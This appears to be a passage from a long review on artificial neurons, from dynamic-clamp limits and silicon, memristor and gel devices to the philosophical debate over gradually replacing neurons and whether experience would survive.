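A model with only two parts shows why simply making the conductance smaller does not solve the problem. Let the cell body and one dendrite each have a leak of 5 nS, and let a conductance of 5 nS join them. A synapse on the dendrite opens 10 nS with a reversal potential 70 mV above rest. The dendrite depolarises by 40 mV and the cell body by 20 mV. An experimenter can produce the same 20 mV by adding 3 nS at the cell body, but the match fails elsewhere:

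| Input | Depolarisation of cell body | Depolarisation of dendrite |
|---|---|---|
| One 10 nS synapse on the dendrite | 20 mV | 40 mV |
| 3 nS added at the cell body | 20 mV | 10 mV |
| Two 10 nS synapses on the dendrite | 25 mV | 51 mV |
| 6 nS added at the cell body | 31 mV | 16 mV |

The second synapse on the dendrite adds little because the first has already brought the local voltage closer to the reversal potential. At the cell body, the voltage stays further from the reversal potential, so doubling the conductance has a larger effect. The dendrite's voltage-gated channels would also respond differently to 10 mV than to 40 mV.

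One solution is to put the electrode on the dendrite. *Integration of Subthreshold and Suprathreshold Excitatory Barrages along the Somatodendritic Axis* describes experiments that did this in pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. The experimenters placed one electrode to measure voltage and another to inject current less than 10 micrometres apart on a dendrite, about 230 micrometres from the cell body, and recorded the output with a third electrode in the cell body. They compared simulated synaptic conductances with fixed currents adjusted to produce the same response to a single input. The responses diverged at higher input rates, because only the simulated conductances lost driving force as the dendrite depolarised.

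*Determination of effective synaptic conductances using somatic voltage clamp* reports a similar arrangement in hippocampal neurons, with the simulated synapse about 100 micrometres along the dendrite. Such recordings inject current at a more realistic location, but only at one or a few locations at a time, and a neuron may have thousands of synapses. Using separate electrodes for current and voltage also reintroduces a small location error because, as Samu and colleagues point out, the voltage in large cells may differ between the two electrodes.

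A computer can also correct for distance. Prinz and colleagues suggested using a model of the neuron's branches to calculate how a distant conductance would affect the cell body, and injecting a current to match. In the two-part example, the correct currents would be 150 picoamperes for one synapse and about 191 for two. If the model of the dendrite was accurate, the cell body would then depolarise by the right amount. But the real dendrite would depolarise by only 10 or 13 mV instead of 40 or 51.

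Another approach is to simulate the dendrite itself and connect it to the living cell. Prinz and Cudmore describe a 2007 system called NeuReal, designed for large artificial dendrites, that could simulate more than 1,000 Hodgkin–Huxley-type conductances at once. The computer calculates the voltage in every part of an artificial dendrite, so the dendrite's channels can respond to the correct local voltage. However, this adds a dendrite to the cell and does not change the conductances on its existing dendrites.

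Errors of timing and of the electrode are engineering limits. Faster computers, steadier timing and better compensation have already reduced them, and a second electrode removes most of the electrode error where the cell is large enough. The location error comes from having only one point of contact, so correcting the voltage at the cell body does not correct it throughout the dendrites. Faster computers will not remove this error. A wholly artificial neuron would avoid it internally because it would have no living dendrites, but its output would still have to act on the dendrites of its living neighbours.

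## Whole neurons built in hardware, 1991–2026

A neuron built entirely in hardware has to generate all of its own currents, whereas in most dynamic-clamp experiments a living cell supplies everything except one or two currents. Some engineers have built circuits whose equations resemble those of ion channels. Others have looked for materials that produce spikes of about the same voltage and energy as a living cell's.

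### Transistors in place of ion channels

Mahowald and Douglas took the first approach in *A silicon neuron* (1991). Their analogue chip imitated, in real time, the ion currents that produce a spike, whereas the lobster group's later electronic neuron did not model separate ion channels. The chip used little power, and many such neurons could fit on one piece of silicon.

The design relies on a physical similarity between transistors and membranes. In a transistor, the voltage at a control terminal sets the current between two other terminals. When the transistor is barely on, only the few charges with enough thermal energy get through, and their number grows exponentially with the control voltage. The fraction of open ion channels also grows almost exponentially at first as the membrane depolarises, for much the same reason. If two transistors share a fixed supply of current, the part that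 flows through one of them follows an S-shaped curve:

I = (I_max/2)[1 + tanh β(V − V_t)]

V_t is the voltage at which half the current flows, and β sets how steep the curve is. The activation curve of an ion channel has nearly the same shape, so a few transistors can reproduce the behaviour of one kind of gate.

By 2010, such chips were highly adjustable. *Analog VLSI Biophysical Neurons and Synapses With Programmable Membrane Channel Kinetics* (Yu and Cauwenberghs, 2010) described a chip with four neurons, 12 synapses and 384 programmable settings. Each neuron had 48 of these settings, which set its conductances, its reversal potentials and the voltage dependence of its gates. Finding the values that would make a chip behave like one particular cell was harder than making the chip adjustable.

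### A circuit fitted to two rat neurons

In *Optimal solid state neurons*, Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues (2019) found the values automatically from recordings of two kinds of neuron in slices of rat brain: pyramidal cells from the hippocampus and respiratory neurons from the brainstem, which fire in time with breathing.

In each gate of their circuit, a small capacitor produces a delayed copy of the membrane voltage, and a circuit with an S-shaped response then turns that copy into a current. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations apply the S-curve first and then the delay. The silicon fixes the steepness of the S-curve, β, at about 14 per volt, but the steepness of real gates varies between kinds of channel. Abu-Hassan and colleagues solved this by adding several S-curves with different thresholds. Nine were enough to closely match the measured activation curve of an A-type potassium channel.

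With only sodium, potassium and leak channels, and ignoring a tiny stray current, the circuit obeys

C dV/dt = [I_m − I_h]₊ − I_n + I_L tanh[β_L(E_L − V)] + αI

I_m and I_h are the activation and inactivation currents for sodium, and the bracketed term is set to zero whenever it would be negative. I_n is the potassium current, and the I_L term is the leak. The constant α scales the injected current, I, for the chip, which represents −100 to +45 mV as 0 to 1.8 volts.

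Abu-Hassan and colleagues describe these equations as similar in form to Hodgkin and Huxley's, but the sodium and potassium terms contain no driving force, V − E, so the potassium current changes only when its gate does. Suitable settings can compensate for this over the voltages used in the fitting, but strictly, the circuit imitates the cell's ion currents and not its conductances.

The full pyramidal version had two kinds of sodium channel, three kinds of potassium channel and a leak channel. The respiratory version had all of these except one of the potassium channels. Both treated the cell as a single point and left out calcium channels, which lie mainly on the dendrites.

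To find the settings, the group used data assimilation, a technique also common in weather forecasting. The experimenters could record only the voltage, so a computer had to find settings, and a course for every hidden gate, that together reproduced it. The recording lasted a little over 0.9 seconds, in steps of 0.02 milliseconds. The computer searched for the smallest value of

(1/2N) Σ {[V(t) − x(t)]² + u(t)²}

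where V is the recorded voltage, x is the model's voltage and N is the number of steps. The quantity u is the strength of an extra term, u(V − x), that pulls the model towards the recording. Without this pull, a model with slightly wrong settings soon fires at the wrong times, and small improvements in the settings hardly reduce the error. With it, the model stays close to the data while the settings improve. Because u² adds to the total, the search also drives u towards zero, and a good solution follows the recording unaided. When u stayed large, the model's later predictions failed.

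### How well the fitted neurons predicted new responses

Each cell received 60 10-second test currents that mixed steps of different sizes and lengths with chaotic oscillations. Abu-Hassan and colleagues fitted the model to a short stretch of one current, then removed the pull and calculated the model's response to the rest of that current and to others. Accurate predictions for currents not used in the fitting are much stronger evidence for the model than a close fit to the original stretch.

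They measured agreement in two ways. The first is 100 per cent minus the typical voltage error as a percentage of the full 1.8-volt range. The second, the spike coincidence factor, counts spikes that the model and the cell fire at nearly the same time and corrects for chance matches.

| Neuron and test | Voltage agreement | Spike coincidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramidal cell, next two seconds of the same recording | 94% | 29% |
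| Pyramidal cell, a different current | 95.5% | 43% |
| Respiratory neuron, later part of the same recording | 95% | 71% |
| Respiratory neuron, a different current | 94% | 56% |
| Simulated Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, two tests | 96.4% | 97% and 91% |

Across all 60 currents, the voltage agreement was between 94 and 97 per cent. An agreement of 94 per cent still corresponds to a typical error of 8.7 mV on the cell's own scale, and the measure depends little on spikes. For example, if a neuron spent 98 per cent of its time at −60 mV and 2 per cent at +20 mV, during spikes, a model that never fired and stayed at the average voltage would score 92 per cent. Such a model would have scored lower in the real tests, because the currents moved the voltage over a wide range.

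The spike coincidence factors are more informative. In the first test of the pyramidal cell, the model probably mistimed most spikes. The circuit's equations were not the main obstacle, since they predicted nearly all the spikes of a simulated Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, although that neuron had only three kinds of channel, no dendrites and no noise. Random fluctuations shift a living cell's spikes from one trial to the next, so even a perfect model would miss some of them. The model should therefore be judged against how closely a cell's own spikes match when it receives the same current twice. The coincidence factors alone do not show how much of the model's error is due to noise.

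The largest errors for both the respiratory neuron and the simulated one came when a test current made the cell more negative than it had been in the data used for fitting. A model fitted to a limited range of inputs can therefore fall well short of functional equivalence. The University of Bristol's press release, *World first as artificial neurons developed to cure chronic diseases*, described artificial neurons that "behave just like the real thing". The figures support a weaker claim, that the models followed the general course of the voltage well but the spike times only moderately.

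The predictions for the living cells also came from a computer solving the circuit's equations, not from a chip. Abu-Hassan and colleagues checked the equations against a chip with sodium, potassium and leak channels. With the same settings and currents, the computed and measured voltages were nearly identical. They report also building six-channel devices. How well a six-channel chip would match a rat neuron depends on whether the equations describe that chip as accurately as they described the simpler one.

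The respiratory neuron used an average of 139 nanowatts when firing 240 times a second, or 579 picojoules per spike. Abu-Hassan and colleagues say this is a billionth of the power an equivalent digital version would use. They intended the chip for medical implants, such as a device to restore the normal link between breathing and heart rate, but they report no experiment connecting it to living tissue.

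Other engineers had already made such a connection with much simpler artificial neurons. Keren, Partzsch and colleagues (2018), in *Closed-loop control of a modular neuromorphic biohybrid*, linked 2,880 hardware neurons to a culture of living rat cortex. Every half millisecond, the equipment sent the hardware the spikes recorded at 60 electrodes. A controller measured how reliably the hardware network responded and adjusted the strength of the next electrical stimulus to the culture. The hardware influenced the living cells only through this adjustment. Its neurons were designed to produce network bursts like the culture's rather than to copy individual cells.

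### Protein nanowires and biological voltages

A chip that works at up to 1.8 volts needs extra circuitry to exchange signals with a neuron, whose spikes are about a tenth of a volt. Jun Yao's laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst has tried to remove this voltage mismatch by building artificial neurons from memristors, devices whose resistance depends on their recent electrical history. In the memristors the laboratory uses, a voltage drives silver into an insulating gap until the silver forms a thin conducting filament and the resistance suddenly drops. When the voltage falls, the filament breaks up and the resistance rises again.

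Earlier memristors typically needed 0.2 to 2 volts to switch. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Bioinspired bio-voltage memristors*, reduced this to 40 to 100 mV with protein nanowires from the bacterium *Geobacter sulfurreducens*, which help silver ions turn into metal. A later paper, *Self-sustained green neuromorphic interfaces*, reports an average switching voltage of 65 mV across 117 devices, at currents as low as 0.1 to 10 nanoamperes. At those currents, the memristor alone would use less than a nanowatt while switching.

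The switching voltage varied between devices with a standard deviation of 14 mV. This error is small for a device that only needs to work at roughly the voltage of a neuron, but large for one meant to copy a particular cell, because sodium conductance depends steeply on voltage.

In *Constructing artificial neurons with functional parameters comprehensively matching biological values* (2025), Fu, Gao and colleagues report building artificial neurons that match living ones in signal amplitude, energy per spike, timing and frequency response. In UMass Amherst's *Jun Yao and Team Create First Artificial Neurons*, Yao says that previous artificial neurons used 10 times the voltage and 100 times the power of the new ones. The laboratory's memristors already worked at biological voltages in 2020, so the main advance in 2025 was matching several quantities in the same artificial neuron.

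Chemicals in the surrounding fluid could also change how these artificial neurons fired. Fu and colleagues call the effect consistent with neuromodulation, in which substances such as proctolin alter a living neuron's activity. Living neurons respond to these substances through receptors, so a similar change in firing does not mean that the device works the same way.

They also connected an artificial neuron to a living cell. The device processed the cell's signals in real time, and its output indicated the cell's state. This is a good test of whether the device can respond to signals as small as a cell's. To replace a neuron, the device would also have to act on living cells and respond to its inputs as the missing neuron would have. Matching the typical size and energy of a spike achieves neither. Two living neurons can produce spikes of similar size and energy and still respond very differently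 to the same input.

### Silver ions and real ion channels

A group led by Joshua Yang at the University of Southern California (USC) built a neuron from a similar silver memristor. According to USC Viterbi's *Artificial neurons developed by USC team replicate biological function* (2025), it takes up the space of a single transistor, where conventional designs need tens to hundreds. The neuron consists of one memristor, one transistor and one resistor. USC Viterbi describes such devices as physically embodying the dynamics of a neuron instead of merely simulating them. This is true of only some features, as a comparison based on the team's account in *Ion-Based Memristive Devices Unlock Compact and Energy-Efficient Neuromorphic Computing* shows:

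| In a living neuron | In the USC device | Resemblance |
|---|---|---|
| Sodium, potassium and calcium ions move through channels | Silver ions move through an oxide | Physical, but with different ions |
| Charge from inputs builds up on the membrane and leaks away | A silver filament grows and dissolves | Analogous |
| Above threshold, sodium current reinforces itself and the cell fires | The filament is completed and the resistance drops | Analogous |
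| Past activity changes how easily the cell fires | Leftover silver affects the next filament | Analogous |

Yang acknowledges that the ions are "not exactly the same" but says that the physics of their motion is very similar. Ions crossing a neuron's membrane carry the current themselves, whereas the silver in the memristor mainly builds a metal bridge, and electrons carry most of the current across it. The device also has no channels that admit one ion and exclude another, so it lacks the reversal potentials that concentration differences produce in a cell. *An ion-electronic hybrid artificial neuron with a widely tunable frequency* describes channel-like control of ion flow as "far beyond the capabilities of current artificial systems".

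The review *Organic Electrochemical Transistors for Neuromorphic Devices and Applications* describes a neuron made from a single transistor of conducting plastic in a salt solution. To imitate the slow opening of potassium channels, which depends on moving gates, the neuron's designers replaced the usual sodium or potassium salt with ammonium bromide. Ammonium ions form hydrogen bonds with the plastic, and these bonds slow the transistor's response.

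Engineers at Penn State have built something physically closer to a neuron's membrane than a silicon circuit is. *Tiny droplets can form soft networks for brain-inspired computing* (Tkacik, 2026) describes how they place lipid-coated water droplets in oil. Where two droplets touch, the lipids form a double layer like a cell membrane, which stores charge and contains voltage-sensitive channels that let ions through. The capacitor, channels and moving ions are all of the same general kind as a neuron's. But the engineers want a soft material for processing signals, and they did not fit the droplets to recordings from any neuron. The silicon circuit of Abu-Hassan and colleagues reproduces a particular cell's voltage better, although it contains none of these materials.

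### Devices connected to living tissue in 2026

Two devices from 2026 sent signals into living nerve tissue. Northwestern University's *Printed Neurons Communicate With Living Brain Cells* describes flexible artificial neurons that engineers made by printing electronic inks onto plastic. In slices of mouse brain, their signals triggered responses from real neurons. An ordinary electrical stimulator can also make neurons fire, so the experiment does not show that the devices could take over a neuron's role.

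The other device passed signals in both directions. *Компьютер из мягкого геля впервые подключили прямо к живому нерву* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on a paper in *Nature Electronics*, describes a soft gel that a Chinese team connected to a rat's cut sciatic nerve. The gel contains several phases with different chemical properties. Ions become trapped where the phases meet and escape at different speeds, so the gel's response to each pulse depends on the pulses before it. Impulses from the nerve changed the gel's state, and the gel altered the nerve signals passing through it.

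According to Antipov, the gel used as little as 0.61 picojoules per pulse. That is about a thousandth of the silicon neuron's 579 picojoules per spike, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the gel imitates the changing strength of a synapse rather than a whole neuron. The team showed in the laboratory that living nerve and an artificial material could affect each other's signals, but they did not restore movement to the rat's limb.

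None of these devices exchanges signals with neurons as a chemical synapse does. An artificial neuron described in 2022 came closer. It detected the neurotransmitter dopamine with a carbon sensor, processed the signal with a memristor and released dopamine from a heat-responsive gel. It could respond to dopamine released by living rat cells. However, heating a gel is very different from the calcium-triggered release of neurotransmitter at a synapse.

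### Different circuits with the same rhythm

A silver device can produce realistic spikes without sodium or potassium channels, so realistic spikes are weak evidence about what produces them. *Artificial transneurons emulate neuronal activity in different areas of brain cortex* compares a single silver-memristor neuron with neurons in three cortical areas of awake macaques. By changing the voltage, the temperature or the surrounding circuit, the experimenters could make the same device reproduce the irregular firing found in each area, even though temperature differences do not explain why the three areas fire differently.

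The same uncertainty arises even between models with identical equations. In 2004, physiologists at Brandeis University simulated 20,250,000 versions of the lobster's pyloric circuit, reduced to three model neurons joined by seven synapses. One neuron represented the pacemaker group, and the other two represented the LP and PY cells. Each neuron had eight kinds of conductance. The simulations covered every combination of five or six variants of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, from zero to 100 nS.

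About 4 million versions, or 20 per cent, fired in the right order. The physiologists then compared 15 measurements of each of these, including the length of the cycle, the length of each cell's burst and the gaps between bursts, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 versions, all 15 fell within the normal range. Two of these had almost indistinguishable rhythms, although the conductances chosen for comparison all differed at least threefold. Even among versions whose 15 measurements were within 10 per cent of one another, most synapses varied over nearly the whole range the group had tested.

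The circuit fitted to rat neurons has a similar ambiguity, which appeared in a test where the correct settings were known. Abu-Hassan and colleagues chose the settings of their three-channel chip, recorded its voltage, and used data assimilation to recover the settings from the recording. Some were within 4 per cent of the true values. But the maximum sodium activation current came out at 9.7 instead of 5, and the setting for the speed of sodium inactivation at 1.1 instead of 0.33. The model with these wrong values still predicted the chip's voltage very well. In the fit to the living respiratory neuron, four of the maximum currents came out between 19.8 and 20, in the same units. These values look more like the edge of the search range than measurements of the cell.

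These results, like the mismatched motor neurons of the crustacean heart circuit, support the claim that neurons are replaceable. Earlier measurements had also found that the same conductance in the same identified neuron differed severalfold between animals. A replacement whose conductances differed from the original's could therefore still be within the species' normal variation.

The same results weaken any claim to have copied a neuron exactly. Even a perfect match in voltage would leave the conductances uncertain, and a match in rhythm leaves them more uncertain still. An engineer who wants to reproduce the original's internal currents has to measure them separately, for example by blocking one channel at a time.

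Although many of the simulated circuits worked, nearly 98 per cent failed the strict test. Every combination of the model neurons could produce a normal rhythm with some set of synapses, but with other synapses the same neurons fell silent, fired continuously or burst in the wrong order. A replacement neuron that worked in one lobster might therefore fail in another lobster with a healthy circuit, so the engineer would have to fit each replacement to the circuit it was joining.

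The strict test also covered only one condition. Living pyloric circuits produce many rhythms as chemical modulators change their conductances, and the Brandeis group noted that requiring the right response to these modulators might rule out some of the successful versions. For instance, two circuits with the same normal rhythm could respond differently to proctolin if the current it switches on has a larger effect in one than in the other. Correct responses to several modulators would therefore be much better evidence that a replacement neuron is functionally equivalent than the return of the normal rhythm, though its conductances might still differ from the original's.

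## The argument from replacing neurons one by one, 1980–2026

Suppose engineers built an artificial neuron that passed all these tests, including the ones with modulators. Suppose a surgeon then replaced a person's neurons with copies of it, one by one, until no living neurons remained. Philosophers have disagreed since 1980 about what would happen to that person's mind.

The argument that experience would survive runs as follows:

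1. An artificial device can replace a neuron and be functionally equivalent to it.
2. Surgeons can repeat the replacement, one neuron at a time, throughout the brain.
3. The person's behaviour and judgements stay the same at every step.
4. A person's experience would not fade away, or switch to something very different, without the person noticing.
5. Therefore the person's experience stays the same, even when every neuron is artificial.

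Noticing a change means forming a new judgement, such as "everything looks dimmer than before". Premise 3 excludes such judgements, so the person notices nothing. Premise 4 then implies that there was no large change. Premises 1 and 2 concern engineering and biology. Premise 3 follows from them if behaviour and judgement depend only on how the parts of the brain affect one another. Most of the philosophical dispute concerns premise 4, which is a claim about experience.

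### Pylyshyn's chips and Searle's patient

The argument began as an objection to the philosopher John Searle, who held in 1980 that a machine could not understand anything merely by running a program, because understanding depends on causal powers that brains have. In *The ‘causal power’ of machines*, a commentary on Searle's article, Pylyshyn (1980) imagined someone whose brain cells are replaced one by one with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. If Searle were right, this person would go on talking exactly as before but would eventually stop meaning anything by it.

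Pylyshyn's example concerns the meaning of words rather than experience. It shows that Searle's view has an odd consequence, but not that the consequence is false, and Searle was willing to accept something similar about consciousness. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he described a patient whose experience shrinks as silicon replaces the brain, while outward behaviour stays normal. Doctors hold up a red object and ask what the patient sees. The patient wants to cry out that everything is going dark, but hears their own voice say, outside their control, "I see a red object in front of me." The philosopher David Chalmers quotes the passage in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995).

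Searle's patient notices the loss, so Searle accepts premise 3 for behaviour but rejects it for judgement. Chalmers replies that nothing in this brain could correspond to the patient's horror. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done without the operation, and in that case they would have supported the ordinary belief that the object looked red. Searle can hardly attribute the horror to the chips, since he doubts that silicon can support thoughts at all.

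This reply is strong against anyone who thinks, as Searle did, that beliefs depend on what the brain is doing. It has less force against a dualist who thinks that beliefs can change while everything physical stays the same. Other sceptics do better to say that the patient's experience fades without the patient noticing.

Searle also suggested that the chips might slowly paralyse the patient. Chalmers excluded this case because the chips would then have failed to do what the neurons did.

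### Chalmers's fading qualia

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks or a headache hurts. Chalmers defends a principle of organizational invariance, which holds that two systems with the same functional organization, in corresponding states, have the same kind of experience. Specifying a functional organization means listing a system's components, the possible states of each, and the rules for what each does next. If s₁ to sₙ are the present states of n components and u is the input from outside, each component follows a rule of the form

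next sᵢ = fᵢ(s₁, …, sₙ, u)

and similar rules give the outputs. The list leaves out what the components consist of. It has to be detailed enough to settle how the system would behave in any situation, and Chalmers thinks that a description at the level of neurons is probably detailed enough for the brain.

The principle is about the laws of nature in the actual world. Chalmers allows that an exact functional copy of a person without any experience is conceivable, but he claims that no such copy could actually occur. Similarly, a world without relativity is conceivable, although relativity holds in our world.

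To argue for it, Chalmers supposes the opposite, that a silicon copy of himself, called Robot, works just as he does but experiences nothing. He then imagines a series of brains between his own and Robot's. In the first, a chip replaces one neuron. Transducers detect the electrical and chemical signals that the neuron would have received, the chip computes the response, and other devices convert it back into signals of both kinds. Once two neighbouring neurons are chips, a digital connection can link them directly. Biochemistry then matters only at the edge of the silicon region, and by the end of the series it plays no essential part. If glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell, turn out to matter, he imagines replacing those too.

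Since Robot has no experience, experience must disappear somewhere in the series. It might vanish all at once, so that replacing a single neuron removed a rich experience of colours and sounds. Chalmers finds this very implausible because it would require a sudden break in the laws of nature unlike any known, and because any breaking point would be arbitrary.

The alternative is that experience fades. Chalmers imagines Joe, whose brain is about halfway through the series of replacements, at a basketball game. Joe exclaims about the bright red and yellow uniforms, but he experiences a tepid pink and a murky brown. He may complain about the noise when he hears only a distant rumble. He reasons as well as anyone and is paying attention, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers argues that conscious beings can generally judge their experience accurately unless they are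 distracted or irrational. Experience also fades when people fall asleep, but their abilities fade too, whereas Joe can still tell similar shades apart.

Some patients with brain damage insist that they can see when they are blind, which looks like a counterexample. Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired, unlike Joe's. He also considers the objection that no chip could reproduce what a neuron does. If so, the principle of organizational invariance would have no silicon copy to apply to, but it could still be correct. A laboratory's failure to build an artificial neuron would therefore not refute the principle, although it would remove the reason to expect a conscious silicon brain.

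### Dancing qualia

The fading argument does not rule out a copy whose experiences are vivid but different. Suppose Chalmers sees red where his silicon copy sees blue. He divides the series between them into ten equal steps. Red and blue differ too much for all ten steps to be unnoticeable, so at least one step must involve a difference that a single person would notice if they had both experiences.

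Chalmers then imagines taking the silicon circuit that makes the difference in that step and installing it in the original brain as a backup, with a switch to choose which circuit is in control. The person sees red when the living circuit is in control and something noticeably different, say blue, when the silicon circuit takes over. Flipping the switch back and forth would make the colours "dance" before the person's eyes. But the rest of the brain receives the same signals either way, so the person would say nothing and notice nothing, even while looking carefully for a change.

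Chalmers adds that if the material mattered, everyone's qualia might already be dancing, because the molecules in living neurons change constantly while the neurons' functions stay much the same. In 1995 he found dancing qualia even harder to accept than fading qualia. According to Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025), Chalmers has since come to regard the fading argument as the stronger of the two.

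Chalmers lists some gaps in the argument. It cannot rule out a slight shift in experience, such as between two nearly identical reds, or a change at the edge of vision where the person is not attending. It also does not directly cover a copy that runs much faster or slower than the original, because swapping the two circuits would change how the brain works. Chalmers thinks none of these exceptions leads to an attractive theory.

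### How exact the copy has to be

Chalmers's chip performs "precisely the same local function" as the neuron, but no real device will match a neuron precisely. A reader commenting on an earlier version of Mogensen's article, *How to resist the fading qualia argument* (2024), argues that brains are noisy and differ from one another, so exact duplication seems unnecessary as long as errors do not build up until the result no longer resembles a plausible state of a conscious brain. Chalmers's 1995 paper does not contain this argument.

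Whether errors build up depends on whether the artificial neurons share them. Suppose that 10,000 artificial neurons each fire at a rate that is wrong by about 5 per cent, in random directions. Their average rate will be wrong by only about 0.05 per cent (5/√10,000). But if a shared design fault makes them all fire 5 per cent too fast, the average will be wrong by the full 5 per cent. Noise in the brain may hide random errors, but it does not make shared errors harmless. Noise can also be part of a neuron's function, as it was in Dorval and White's stellate cells.

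If the copy is only approximate, the person might sometimes choose different words, though the original brain might have done so too. Premise 3 then has to say that the person behaves and judges in ways that the original brain could equally well have produced. The conclusion also needs the assumption that a small difference in function makes at most a small difference to experience. This is plausible, but it does not follow from organizational invariance, which applies only to systems with the same organization.

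### Benitez, Pennartz and Senn's neuromorphic twin

The neuroscientists Benitez, Pennartz and Senn (2023) have tried to make the thought experiment more realistic. In *The conductor model of consciousness, our neuromorphic twins, and the human-AI deal*, they argue that an artificial brain should be capable of consciousness if its neurons and connections work in a way "similar enough" to biological ones. They base this argument on neuromorphic hardware, which uses analogue neurons that exchange spikes and connections that change strength as the network learns. They are responding to Thomas Fuchs, who objects that computer chips differ too much from neurons to replace even the first one faithfully.

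Benitez and colleagues give the example of a child born with a disorder of movement and speech. Doctors give the child a soft implant, the "enTwin", that learns alongside the child's brain. It receives signals from the limbs and the speech muscles, and from smart glasses and ear plugs. The child's blood sugar controls the implant's energy supply. A language model inside the implant infers what the child is trying to say, and the implant stimulates muscles to help the child say it. It might also learn to predict the child's feelings. Engineers later copy what many such implants have learned and use it to design a complete artificial brain in a robot's body. Benitez and colleagues conclude that if every piece of this brain can help produce conscious experience in human patients, there is no reason why the whole could not be conscious too.

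That "if" is difficult to establish. An implant might help a child speak without contributing to the child's experience, just as a hearing aid helps someone hear without being part of what feels the sound. Benitez and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that whether artificial neurons reproduce qualia "remains inaccessible from a third person's perspective".

The enTwin also differs from Chalmers's series because it works beside the brain and learns the same tasks. This weakens the argument, since the enTwin could succeed at those tasks with a different internal organization, and organizational invariance would then not apply to it. Existing hardware does not fit easily into the original thought experiment either. Benitez and colleagues note that silicon neurons can run orders of magnitude faster than living ones. Engineers would have to slow them down before they could replace living neurons.

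Benitez and colleagues apply their conclusion to artificial agents in general and propose an extended Turing test, which examines an agent's internal circuits as well as its behaviour. To pass, an agent must have networks that interpret sensory input, networks that generate imagined input, a "conductor" that keeps track of which is which, and a component that represents its needs and signals threats. Failing would suggest only that the agent lacks human-like consciousness, since other kinds might exist. The test accepts the right circuits in any material, so it assumes substrate independence and cannot provide evidence for it.

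They also propose a "deal" in which engineers design such agents not to suffer and society does not grant them rights equal to humans'.

### Whether to trust the person's own judgement

Premise 4 relies on people's ability to tell what they are experiencing. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, question whether that ability would survive the replacement of neurons. They criticise the philosopher Susan Schneider's Chip Test, in which a chip takes over from part of a living brain while the person examines their own experience. If the person finds nothing missing, the surgeon replaces the next part. If the person still finds nothing missing after every part has been replaced, Schneider concludes that the chips can support consciousness.

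Udell and Schwitzgebel argue that this test has an "audience problem". It is meant for people who suspect that someone with a silicon brain could claim to be conscious without being so, since anyone who trusts a fully silicon person's claim does not need the test. But people who distrust that claim have little reason to trust the same claim from someone who is nine-tenths silicon.

A sceptic can doubt a partly silicon person's reports of experience whether or not introspection, the process by which people observe their own experience, can be wrong. Some philosophers think it can, in which case the person might be mistaken. Others think genuine introspection is always right, but then the sceptic can doubt whether the person is genuinely introspecting, because the same words might come from some other process.

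Schwitzgebel extended the objection to Chalmers in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024). Someone neutral about Robot trusts Chalmers's reports about his experience but not Robot's. That person could extend the trust along the series towards Robot, or the distrust back towards Chalmers. The set-up does not determine which to do, or how far. Anyone who assumes that Joe would be right about his experience is assuming much of what the argument was supposed to prove.

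Schwitzgebel illustrates this with a deliberately simple model of introspection, in which one part of the brain forms judgements about experience by sending queries to the other parts. In the example, a surgeon replaces the visual area with chips, and the introspective area sends them a query about whether there is an experience of red. Functionally equivalent chips have to send back the same answer as the neurons would have, whether or not they support any experience. If the experience has gone, the person will therefore be wrong about having it, even though the introspective area is working normally. Schwitzgebel compares this to a device that turns the light from a red tree green before it reaches someone's eyes, so that even a person with excellent vision would call the tree green.

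The same model applies to dancing qualia. The switch changes which circuit responds to the query but not the response, so even if qualia depend on the material, we should expect the person not to notice.

Chalmers can partly reply that, unlike Schneider, he does not need to use the person's reports as evidence. He expects Joe to report vivid colours whether or not they have faded, and argues that it would be very strange for a rational and attentive person to be so wrong. That claim rests on experience with ordinary people. Schwitzgebel objects that ordinary people have never had chips in their brains that send the right signals without the experience, so their reliability is weak evidence of Joe's. Ned Block adds, in a 2023 book that Mogensen discusses, that calling Joe healthy just because he functions as Chalmers does begs the question. If Joe's experience has faded, his introspection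 has gone badly wrong, which could itself count as a malfunction.

The objection undermines premise 4 as a way of persuading a neutral person, but it does not show that experience would fade. Schwitzgebel accepts that it would be more elegant to treat Chalmers, Joe and Robot alike. He favours a conclusion similar to Chalmers's, but on the different grounds that many intelligent species probably exist and humans are unlikely to be among a lucky few made of the right material. Chalmers offered his thought experiments as a "plausibility argument", not as a proof.

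### Experience that ends without fading

Other critics accept that people judge their own experience well and deny that the series must contain someone like Joe. One way to do this is to defend a sudden loss. Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, point out that a system's stable state can change abruptly when something it depends on changes only slightly. Mogensen describes their example, in which the vividness of experience, H, changes over time according to

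dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

Here L corresponds to the number of active neurons in the brain, evidently on a scale that allows negative values. Setting dH/dt to zero gives the values at which vividness can stay constant. These are H = 0 and, as long as L is at least −¼,

H² = ½[1 ± √(1 + 4L)]

The plus sign gives the stable state with vivid experience. H is 1 at L = 0 and declines to about 0.71 as L falls to −¼. Just below −¼, the square root is no longer a real number, so the vivid state disappears and H falls to zero. Replacing one more neuron could therefore end an experience that was still about 70 per cent as vivid as at L = 0.

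Mogensen objects that there is no reason to think that vividness follows an equation of this kind. H also passes through every value between 0.71 and zero as it falls, and the equation alone does not determine how long this takes in seconds. During the fall, the person would have faded experiences while still judging them to be vivid, so at best the example makes Joe's condition brief. Chalmers made much the same point about nonlinear systems in 1995.

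Mogensen's own proposal relies on vagueness. Early in the series, the person definitely has the full, vivid experience of the game, and by the end they definitely have none. In between, it is indeterminate whether they have the original experience, but they definitely have no other. It is never true that the person sees faded colours, so nobody is in Joe's position. It is also not true of any particular neuron that replacing it ended the experience.

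This description fits a theory on which an experience is a large-scale pattern of brain activity. The pattern stays the same as chips replace neurons, but it becomes less and less clear that the pattern is brain activity. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace the metal with gold, a tiny piece at a time. At some stage it is unclear whether there is still a bronze statue, but there is never a bronze statue of anyone else.

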